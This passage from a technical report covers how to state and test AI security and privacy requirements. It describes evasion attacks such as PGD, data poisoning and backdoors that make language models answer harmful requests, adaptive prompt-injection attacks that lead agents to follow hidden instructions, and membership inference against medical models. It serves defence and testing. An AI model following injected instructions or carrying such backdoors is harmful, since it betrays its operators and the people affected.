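|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Robustness | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Privacy | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Fairness | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2.1 |

Security has the second-lowest mean of all 11 attributes, and only fairness does worse. Privacy is more interesting than its mean suggests. Four people called it critically important, and only correctness received more 5s. Eight gave it a 1 or a 2, and nobody chose the middle of the scale. (The median for both attributes is 2. Wang and colleagues give it as 1, apparently because their chart counts from 0.)

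The earlier version defined robustness as stable performance on new or noisy data and put protection against attacks under security. The later version, *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists nine attributes and has no separate entry for security. Judging by their roles and years of experience, its 15 interviewees are the same people. Robustness now includes resistance to adversarial inputs, and 12 of the 15 interviewees rate robustness 4 or 5.

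In 2024 only six of 14 interviewees had given a high rating. The later version had one more rating, which can account for at most one of the six additional high scores. Ratings hardly changed for attributes whose meaning stayed about the same. Efficiency went from ten high ratings out of 14 to 11 out of 15, and ten people gave fairness a 1 or a 2 both times. So the wider definition is the most likely cause of the increase, although some interviewees may also have changed their minds.

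In the 2024 version, an engineer in financial risk control rated robustness 3 and explained that data in that field is stable, a reason unrelated to attackers. In the 2026 version, the same engineer rated it 5, explaining that a generative model has to withstand malicious prompts and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

Wang and colleagues merged robustness and security because their interviewees regarded both as one question of how well a model holds up under adversarial or abnormal conditions, and because the interviews produced no new security issue that fell outside robustness. However, the merged score doesn't show how many of the 12 had attackers in mind. Someone who read only the 2026 version might conclude that practitioners take attacks on models very seriously, while someone who read only the 2024 version would conclude the opposite.

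Besides the 15 interviews, each version includes a survey of 50 people, but neither group of respondents rated the importance of the attributes. In 2024 they said how far they agreed with 21 working practices, and in 2026 a separately recruited group said how far they agreed with statements summarising the interviews. The only 2026 result that bears on the ranking is that 43 of the 50 respondents agreed that the list of attributes covered their main concerns without redundancy, so few seem to have missed a separate heading for security.

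### Who gives high ratings, and why

The reasons people gave in the 2024 interviews are more useful than the average ratings. Interviewees usually based their privacy ratings on the data they worked with. The engineer in financial risk control gave privacy a 5 because the company trains on highly sensitive records. The company does all its training inside the client's own data centre and never uses cloud services. A data scientist working on recommendations gave it a 4 because the data is less sensitive but still identifies people. Two interviewees who look for weaknesses in program code and one who gathers business intelligence gave it a 1 because they use only public data. In the 2026 version, privacy ratings still cover the whole scale, and Wang and colleagues link the high ones to data-protection law.

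Three of the four people for whom security was a main focus build products that detect fake documents, financial fraud or deepfakes (realistic fake images of people), so security is the purpose of their products. A deepfake detector can serve that purpose well and still be easy to fool with a slightly altered image, so a high security rating from its developer does not show that anyone has protected the detector itself.

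Only the fourth practitioner, an engineer who works on text summaries, talked about defending a model against attack. The engineer's company trains on data from its users' interactions, so a user could poison the model. Most of the others said that outsiders have no direct access to their models. One had built a model that only an internal team uses.

Several also considered security somebody else's job. In their companies, software engineers secure the whole product and build a protective layer between the model and the outside world. This probably lowers the ratings in any study that interviews mainly ML staff, and software engineers might well give higher ones. The division of labour works for passwords, encryption and access rights, but it works badly for attacks that come through legitimate use, such as the clinic's altered scan. The protective layer would let that scan through to a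 model whose developers thought security was being handled elsewhere.

The hospital group has nearly every reason that the interviewees gave for a high rating. It trains on patients' records, sells access to outsiders and may retrain its scan model on corrections that customers send in. A company that analyses public web pages for its own staff has none of these reasons, and could sensibly rate both attributes 1. If the hospital group rated them 5 in the same survey, the average would be 3, which would describe neither organisation.

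## How can resistance to adversarial attacks be stated and tested as a requirement?

To build and test for security, the hospital group's engineers need to know which attacker to expect, how much that attacker may change, and what number the system must reach. A security rating of 5 specifies none of these. These details differ for evasion, poisoning and prompt injection because each attack enters the system at a different point. Tests for evasion are the best developed.

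### How a small change flips an answer

The scan model turns a scan's pixels into a score and flags the scan if the score passes a threshold. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, small changes that all push the same way would add up, as they do in the risk score. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε could move the score by at most

ε · Σ |*w*ᵢ|,

where the *w*ᵢ are the weights. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels, the weights average 0.01 in size, and the attacker may change each pixel by 1% of the range from black to white. The score can then move by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. A scan that was 0.6 below the threshold becomes urgent, though a radiologist would probably see no difference.

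For small changes to any particular scan, a neural network behaves much like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training computes gradients to adjust the weights, and an attacker who has the model can use the same method to adjust the pixels.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because slightly altered versions of the training scans never enter the calculation.

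### The limit and the score

Every test of evasion fixes a perturbation limit, because without one an attacker could replace the scan with another. The usual limit for pictures is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the change and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Computers commonly store brightness in 256 levels, so each value may move by up to eight levels. Another common limit, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.5, caps the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The two limits are not interchangeable, because changing every value in a small colour picture with 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, more than three times what the second limit allows.

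Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right when each may be altered within the limit:

RA(ε) = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ]

Here *f* is the model, *x*ᵢ is one of the *n* test inputs and *y*ᵢ is its correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an input counts as wrong if any permitted change makes the model answer incorrectly. Leaving the input unaltered is also a permitted change, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

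A robust accuracy figure means little without its perturbation limit. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one network design with one training method scored 46.95% at a limit of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The test has ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%.

Researchers disagree about whether 8/255 is a sensible limit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that it is unrealistically strong, because attacks at that limit alter images so much that even simple algorithms detect nearly all of them. That holds for attacks that don't try to avoid detection, but an attacker can fool an image classifier and its detector at the same time, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The better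 reason to question 8/255 is that it comes from a research convention for small photographs. A requirement should base its limit on the threat model, specifically on what the particular attacker can change without getting caught.

### Testing with gradients

The standard test searches for a harmful change by following the gradient. Its name is projected gradient descent (PGD), and it works like this:

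1. The tester takes a test input and adds a small random change within the limit.
2. The tester computes the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, for every pixel.
3. Every pixel moves by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Any pixel that has moved further than the limit from its original value goes back to the limit.
5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and checks whether the answer has become wrong.

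In symbols, each round computes *x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + η · sign ∇*L*(*x*ₜ)), where η is the step size, *L* is the loss and Π is the return to the limit in step 4. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, uses typical settings of 8/255 for the limit, 2/255 for the step size and 100 rounds. A pixel can get from its original value to the limit in four steps, so most of the rounds are spent searching for the combination of changes that does the most damage.

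Some defences, such as rounding numbers inside the network, make the gradient useless to PGD without making the model any harder to fool, so the attack can fail even when the model is not robust. One warning sign is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, because an attacker who knows less about the model should not do better. *Auto-ART* screens for such discrepancies before the main test. It also tests each model under several kinds of perturbation limit, because a model can be robust under one and not another.

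To make results comparable, researchers mostly use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune. Some use gradients and others use only the model's outputs. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, based a public ranking on AutoAttack. They also invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, so that researchers would not simply adapt their defences to AutoAttack.

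Those submissions have changed the ranking. One model on RobustBench has the highest AutoAttack score in the table, 75.28%, but ranks second because an attack adapted to its design reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. Another model falls from 71.28% to 64.20%. A defence from 2020 falls from 18.50% to 7.40%, and an adaptive attack reduced a related model's accuracy to 0.16%. Even a good standard test can therefore overstate robust accuracy by several points, so a requirement should refer to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

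### Adversarial training and its price

The main defence against evasion is adversarial training. In each round of training, the algorithm first runs a short attack on the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered inputs right. Formally, it looks for weights θ that minimise the worst-case loss:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ)

Adversarial training has to run the attack inside the training loop, against the current model. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed collection of old attacks does not generalise. With ten attack steps per round, adversarial training needs roughly eleven gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one.

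RobustBench shows progress in resistance to adversarial attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR figures are the lowest known ones on RobustBench, and the ImageNet figure is from AutoAttack.

| Test and model | Limit | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
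| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 2018 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, leading model | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, leading model | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, leading model | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 test, the undefended model classifies nearly 95 of every 100 pictures correctly, but none when they are attacked. The best defended model classifies roughly 94 correctly, and attacks cause it to misclassify about 20 of those. On the harder CIFAR-100 test, the best model classifies fewer than half of the pictures correctly under attack. Progress has come largely from scale. The CIFAR-10 leader trained on 300 million synthetic pictures as well as the 50,000 real ones, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet with a billion-parameter model and a billion training pictures. A hospital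 group with a few hundred thousand scans could not copy either approach.

The leading CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended one, but this gap understates the accuracy lost to the defence, because the defended model is far larger and was trained on far more data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with better-chosen undefended ones. The table gives the average difference in standard accuracy, in percentage points. The middle column uses only pairs with exactly the same network design.

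| Test and limit | Against the same design | Against the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The same-design column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to the defence, although Bunzel took the undefended accuracies from published sources with differing training recipes. The loss varies a lot, and two defended models were each about 0.4 points more accurate than the closest available undefended design.

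Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On Bunzel's ImageNet averages, a defended model classifies about 73% of ordinary pictures and 47% of attacked ones correctly, while the same design without the defence gets about 82% and, if RobustBench's CIFAR-10 result is a guide, close to 0%. If *a* is the share of pictures that come from attackers, the two make equally many mistakes when 8.5 · (1 − *a*) = 46.7 · *a*, which gives *a* ≈ 15%. Below that share, the defence causes more errors than it prevents, and few services face attackers in 15% of their traffic. However, the calculation treats all errors alike, and attackers choose the errors that benefit them. A hospital group could reasonably accept some extra mistakes on ordinary pictures to prevent a fraud, but it should know it is making that exchange, particularly when the extra mistakes harm patients and the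 fraud harms whoever pays the bill.

### Measured and certified robustness

If AutoAttack fails on a scan, another attack may still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs for which a program has proved that no change within the allowed limit alters the model's correct answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be below certified accuracy.

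One RobustBench entry, a small five-layer network, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and a measured one of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. None of the models near the top of the table has such a guarantee. But the small network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is too low for a commercial scan model.

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks that are too large for such proofs. The engineer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the model gives the winning answer on at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is more than one half, then no change shorter than

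R = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Changing the input by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. Of all models with the same winning share *p*, the most fragile is one whose boundary between two answers is a flat surface at right angles to that shift. Its winning share falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half until the length of δ reaches σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

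A radius of 0.64 allows only small changes. If the change is spread evenly, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR picture can shift by about 3/255, and each pixel in a 1,024 by 1,024 scan can shift by about a sixth of one brightness level. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, which falls outside the guarantee. Raising σ enlarges the radius, but noise with σ = 0.5 already has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, and much more noise would destroy fine detail in a scan.

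Certification also adds computing to every scan, because the engineer can only estimate *p* by sampling. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9, the engineer needs at least 66 noisy copies, even if the model gives the same answer on all of them. Each scan would then take at least 66 times as much computing, which makes it hard to keep a promise to answer within ten seconds. In return, the group gets a guarantee that future attacks cannot overturn, which no measured score offers. For a model with few inputs, such as the 20-field risk score, a certificate may well be the better choice. An engineer can check a weighted sum exactly with the formula ε · Σ|*w*ᵢ|, without any noise.

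### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning attacks take place before the model exists. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. Label flipping changes the labels of training examples. Clean-label poisoning uses examples that look legitimate and have the right labels, but that the attacker has chosen or altered so that the model later gets a particular input wrong. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model behave as the attacker wants when a certain trigger appears.

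Systems that keep learning from their users are the easiest for attackers to reach. Kakkad and colleagues describe a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter and trained on its conversations there. Within 24 hours, hostile users had taught it to post abuse. The hospital group would face the same risk, though it would develop more slowly, if it retrained its scan model on corrections from customers.

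Backdoors are the hardest of the three to test for. Suppose a contractor puts a small mark in the corner of some harmless scans and labels them urgent. The model may learn that the mark means "urgent", and any clinic that knows about the mark can use it to get a scan flagged. The group's usual test would miss the backdoor, because none of its test scans has the mark and the model reads unmarked scans as well as ever.

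Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers used to think in terms of the percentage of training data an attacker had to poison, which suggested that large models were safer because the attacker would have to supply far more text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each consisting of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote normally until it met the trigger and produced gibberish afterwards.

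The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

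Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler backdoor might need more examples. Further training on clean text weakened a related backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that commercial models go through. They also did not test image models, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to the hospital's scans.

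Even so, the result means that a limit on poisoned data has to be a count rather than a percentage. For the largest model in the study, a requirement that "no more than 0.1% of the training data may come from unchecked sources" would allow 260 million unchecked tokens, over 600 times as many as the attack used.

### Checking where data and model files come from

Testing the finished model can miss a backdoor, so much of the defence has to come earlier, from records of who supplied what. Suppose 20 contractors each labelled 5,000 of the hospital group's 100,000 training scans, one of them deliberately mislabelled 250, and two honest radiologists disagree on 2% of scans. If a second radiologist re-reads 1,000 scans picked at random from the whole collection, the group should expect about 20 honest disagreements and two or three caused by the deliberate mislabelling, too few for anyone to notice.

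If the group has recorded who labelled each scan, it can re-read 400 scans from each contractor. An honest contractor would have about eight disagreements and the dishonest one about 28, which stands out. The price is 8,000 second readings. This check fails against clean-label poisoning, where the labels are correct, and against an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts. It does turn a vague duty to "vet the data" into something that a tester can try out:

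*Before each retraining, a tester shall plant 250 mislabelled scans among those of one contributor, in a copy of the training data. The group's checks shall identify that contributor before training starts.*

Model files need separate checks because many teams start from a model that somebody else trained and continue training it on their own data, and the result may keep what the original model learned. The publisher can issue a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single byte, and the team can compare it with the file it received. A match shows only that nobody has altered the file since the publisher made the fingerprint, so a model trained on poisoned data will still match. Some model file formats can also carry program code that runs when somebody opens the file, so a team should use a format that stores only numbers.

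IsecT's guide to *ISO/IEC 27090* notes that the standard concentrates on detecting attacks, and that passive, general-purpose controls can work even against undetected attacks. Two such controls are keeping records of origin and restricting how many scans any one person may label. The restriction caps the damage from a contractor whom the re-reading misses.

### Prompt injection: why fixed tests mislead

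The hospital group would be at risk of prompt injection if it added a language-model assistant that reads referral letters and books appointments. Somebody could hide an instruction in a letter. The model receives its operator's instructions and the letter as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, a weakness comparable to SQL injection in databases.

Resistance to adversarial attacks is measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts or tasks in which the attacker gets what they want. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. When the researchers used attacks that adapt to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

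In each round of an automated attack, a separate language model writes candidate texts. A program runs them against the defended system, scores how close each came to the goal, and returns the best to that model as a basis for the next batch. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the same kinds of defence by hand.

Some of the defences repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or mark which text to trust. The attack success rate against these defences was as low as 1% with the fixed attacks of a standard test, but above 95% with the adaptive search. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Most of the four filters, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, failed more than 90% of the time, and the best failed 71% of the time.

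One defence relied on attackers not knowing its design. It ran the model twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raised an alarm if both runs took the same action. The search beat it 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked. When the attacker knew the design, the search soon found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

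A fixed test set has the same weakness as adversarial training on old attacks. A defence trained on a list of known attacks blocks those attacks and similar ones, but an attacker can write something different. The attacker also learns something from each refusal about where the boundary lies. A fixed test set does not adapt to refusals, so it measures how well the defence resists attackers who give up after one try.

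In 2025, people were still better than programs at attacking language models. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. Against image models, however, simple algorithms such as PGD beat any human. Testers can therefore get far with software on image models, but they should also hire people to test language models.

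### What became of the pass mark in 2026

Models have improved since. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), by autumn 2026 fewer than 1% of the attacks that human contestants had written against other models succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That result is not enough to show that a model meets a resistance requirement, because adapted attacks can succeed more often.

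Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, did this for agents that browse the web. The agent gets a task, such as answering a question from a page, and the page contains an injected instruction. Most of the injections in their collection come from real websites. They ran 1,024 tasks against each of seven models, trying the original injection first. If it failed, a program revised the text based on the agent's response and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The table shows five of the seven models.

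| Model behind the agent | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, goal is an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The fixed test misjudges how the models rank as well as how vulnerable they are. On the original injections, GPT-5.5 scores best and Sonnet 5 looks four times as vulnerable, but Sonnet 5 resists far better once the attacker adapts. Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 tie on the fixed test but are almost 17 points apart under adaptive attack. A buyer who set a pass mark of 1% on the fixed test would have accepted Kimi K2 and rejected Sonnet 5.

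The last column counts only tasks in which the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than just give a wrong answer. For most uses this is the more serious harm, and the better models resist it much more often. The seven models did not include the newest ones, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Many of the researchers work for Perplexity, which also contributed a detector that does well in the paper, but the adaptive results do not depend on that detector.

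Chen and colleagues also found that a model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injected instruction, the same model flagged that page as an attack when its only task was to look for one. A requirement that the model "shall detect prompt injections" would therefore not ensure that it resists them. The best general-purpose model also wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages as attacks.

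Whether a system meets a requirement also depends on whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without its final message revealing the attack. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, at 0.5%, but attacks on it still succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

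A requirement such as "the attack success rate shall be below 1%" is incomplete because it doesn't give the number of attempts. The same system can have a success rate of 0.5% per attempt and 27% per task. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would be 1 − 0.995⁶⁴ ≈ 27%. This conversion is only rough, since some scenarios are much easier than others and people learn from failure.

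The same contest shows that a purchased collection of attacks is a poor test, because a strong model can easily pass a test set written against weaker ones. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

*AutoPI* (2026) points out that robustness is a worst-case property, so even an adaptive test can overstate it by leaving out one technique for building injections. A pass mark is still useful, but it needs to be reported with how hard the testers tried, what they knew and when they ran the test. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their contest every quarter with new scenarios, which suggests that a result may go out of date within months.

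### A requirement for the scan model

The hospital group's most plausible evader is the clinic that earns more for urgent cases. A radiologist will read each flagged scan, so an altered one must still look genuine. That gives the group a way to choose the limit. It can show radiologists pairs of original and altered scans and take the largest change that they cannot pick out better than by guessing. Suppose the answer is 4/255 of the range from black to white. Written out, with invented numbers, the requirement could be:

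*A clinic wants a non-urgent scan flagged as urgent and may change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. A tester who has the model's weights and knows its defences shall play the clinic, using AutoAttack and then at least ten working days of attacks designed for this model. Of 2,000 scans that radiologists judged non-urgent, the model shall leave at least 1,630 unflagged, whichever attack is used. On unaltered scans, it shall flag at least 95 of every 100 that radiologists judged urgent.*

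*The result expires after twelve months. It expires at once if the group retrains the model, changes how it prepares scans or adds a defence, or if somebody publishes a stronger attack on models of this kind. Each retest shall include every attack that has succeeded before and at least one new one.*

The test assumes a white-box attacker, which is the cautious choice and covers the possibility that the weights leak. The figure of 1,630 allows for sampling error, since the model has to score about 81.5% on a sample of 2,000 for the group to be 95% sure that the true share is at least 80%. The requirement includes the sentence about urgent scans because a model that never flagged anything would pass the first test perfectly. That sentence also makes the group check whether adversarial training has made the model worse at flagging urgent scans. If the group cannot meet both numbers, it has to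 decide which one to relax.

The 80% target may not be attainable. The best CIFAR-10 model reaches 74% at twice the limit, but it only has to distinguish ten classes and was trained on 300 million extra images. Results on photographs are also a poor guide to results on scans. The group would have to train a trial model before signing a contract that requires 80%.

Even if the model passes the test, a clinic could still get almost one in five altered scans past it. The clinic could also rotate a scan or send another patient's, which the limit doesn't cover. The group can deal with some of this outside the model. A clinic that searches for a harmful change through the interface has to send many near-copies of the same scan, which the service can count and block. The group can also call a clinic whose share of urgent cases suddenly doubles.

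## How does a trained model leak its training data, and how is the leak measured?

A clinic that alters a scan makes the model answer wrongly. The hospital's models could also harm people while answering every request correctly, because their answers can reveal information about the patients whose records trained them. The group has to define a leak before it can write a requirement against one.

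### Three problems called data leakage

Engineers most often use "data leakage" for train-test contamination. If 300 of the 2,000 test scans had slipped into the training set, the group would overestimate the model's accuracy, but no patient would be harmed. One practitioner in the survey by Lewis and colleagues used the term this way, remarking that a team can stop data leakage when it tests a traditional model but can never rule it out for a language model, because the team does not know what data the model was trained on.

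Training-data leakage can harm the people whose records the model learned from. An engineer in financial fraud detection warned Wang and colleagues in an interview that a model can memorise financial records and repeat them.

A system can also leak confidential text that was never in its training data. For example, the hospital's language-model assistant might fetch another patient's referral letter from the database and quote it, or a log file might keep everything that clinics type. The weights contain none of this text, and the remedy is ordinary access control. A tester can check for this leak by logging in as one clinic and asking for another clinic's letters. Deleting a letter from the database and the logs also ends this leak, but it would not end a leak from the weights.

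Contamination and training-data leakage are different problems, but the same kind of test can be used for both. It checks whether particular data was used to train a model, such as exam questions that a researcher is concerned about or a patient's record that an insurer is interested in. Flaws in the test therefore affect both uses.

### Why a model memorises

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training examples. A network can do this by learning a pattern that also holds for new cases or by fitting individual examples. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) mentions the known result that standard networks can learn even a dataset with randomly assigned labels, where there is no pattern to find.

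A model is overfitted when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. Overfitting makes leakage worse on average, but it is a poor guide to whether an attacker can be sure that a particular person's data was used in training. Carlini and colleagues trained image models that labeled every training picture correctly. The ImageNet models were more overfitted, since they labeled about 65% of new pictures correctly and the CIFAR-10 models about 90%. Yet an attacker who wanted to be nearly certain of each guess did better against the CIFAR-10 models.

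Rare records are the most exposed. Suppose one of the risk score's 20 fields is a yes-or-no marker for a rare condition, and only one patient in the training data has it. Every other patient has a zero there, so that patient's record alone determines the marker's weight. Training makes the weight positive if the patient had the bad outcome and negative if not. A customer can send the same record with and without the marker and see whether the score rises. If the customer knows who has the condition, this reveals that patient's outcome. The leak occurs even though the model has only 21 parameters and would show no sign of overfitting.

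Repetition in the training data also affects what a model memorises. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Phi 4, a model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, on one such book. The only passages it had memorised were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible, which appear in many places online. In the hospital's data, the equivalent is a patient who has had 40 scans, or a paragraph that doctors have copied from one letter to the next for years. Removing duplicates before training is a simple precaution, but it would not remove the 40 scans, which are all different, and the group may need them.

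Carlini and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that a model must memorise some of its training data to be as accurate as possible on new cases. For example, if the training data contains only one scan of a rare tumour, a model that retains nothing of that scan will probably miss that tumour in a new scan.

### Membership inference, step by step

In this kind of attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. Researchers first tried the attack on medical datasets and later applied it to ML models. The simplest method is to guess "yes" whenever the model's loss on the record falls below a threshold. This works badly because records differ in difficulty. Almost any model will be right about an ordinary scan, whether or not it trained on that scan.

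The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, judges each record against its own history:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, draws many random samples from it, and adds the record to half of them.
2. The attacker trains a comparison model on each sample, copying the target's design as closely as possible.
3. For each comparison model, the attacker notes *p*, the probability that it gives to the record's correct label, and converts it to φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The values of φ roughly follow a normal distribution, which those of *p* do not.
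4. The attacker works out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ twice, once for the models that trained on the record ("in") and once for those that did not ("out").
5. The attacker queries the target model, computes its φ, and compares how well the two distributions explain it:

Λ = *N*(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / *N*(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here *N* is the height of the normal curve at φ. If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

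In an invented example, models that never trained on a scan of a rare tumour give the correct label a probability of about 50% (φ = 0), and models that trained on it give about 95% (φ ≈ 3). The standard deviation of φ is 1 in both groups. The target model gives 92% (φ ≈ 2.44), a value about 17 times as likely if the model trained on the scan (Λ ≈ 17). For an ordinary scan, φ might average 4.0 without training and 4.2 with it. If the target model gives 99% (φ ≈ 4.60), Λ is only 1.1, which is almost no evidence that it trained on the scan. With a single loss threshold, the ordinary scan would look more likely to be a member, because the target model gives its correct label a higher probability.

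The attack is practical against models of modest size. Carlini and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so their 256 comparison models took roughly 26 hours of computing. The attack worked just as well when the comparison models shared no training data with the target. An attacker can also train only the models without the record, in advance, and then test whether the target's φ is suspiciously high. This version takes less computing and found at most a fifth fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still described the likelihood-ratio attack as the state of the art for anyone with enough comparison models.

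The attack also depends on what the interface returns. The hospital's risk score is a probability, which step 5 needs. The scan model could return only its flag, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks that see only labels can succeed at low error rates. A tester should therefore not assume that returning only the flag protects the training data.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong score

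An attack's false-positive rate is the share of non-members (records that were not in the training data) that it wrongly labels as members, and its true-positive rate is the share of members that it finds. Balanced accuracy, the older measure, is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members.

Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show why balanced accuracy is misleading. One determines with certainty whether 0.1% of people were in the training data and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, even though the first completely exposes one person in a thousand and the second is useless.

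"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Suppose an attack identifies 2% of members at that rate. Its balanced accuracy is (2% + 99.9%) / 2 = 50.95%, barely better than guessing. But among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, it flags 200 members and 10 non-members, so about 95% of the people it flags are members.

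The ranking of real attacks changes as well. These are some of the results that Carlini and colleagues measured on image classifiers:

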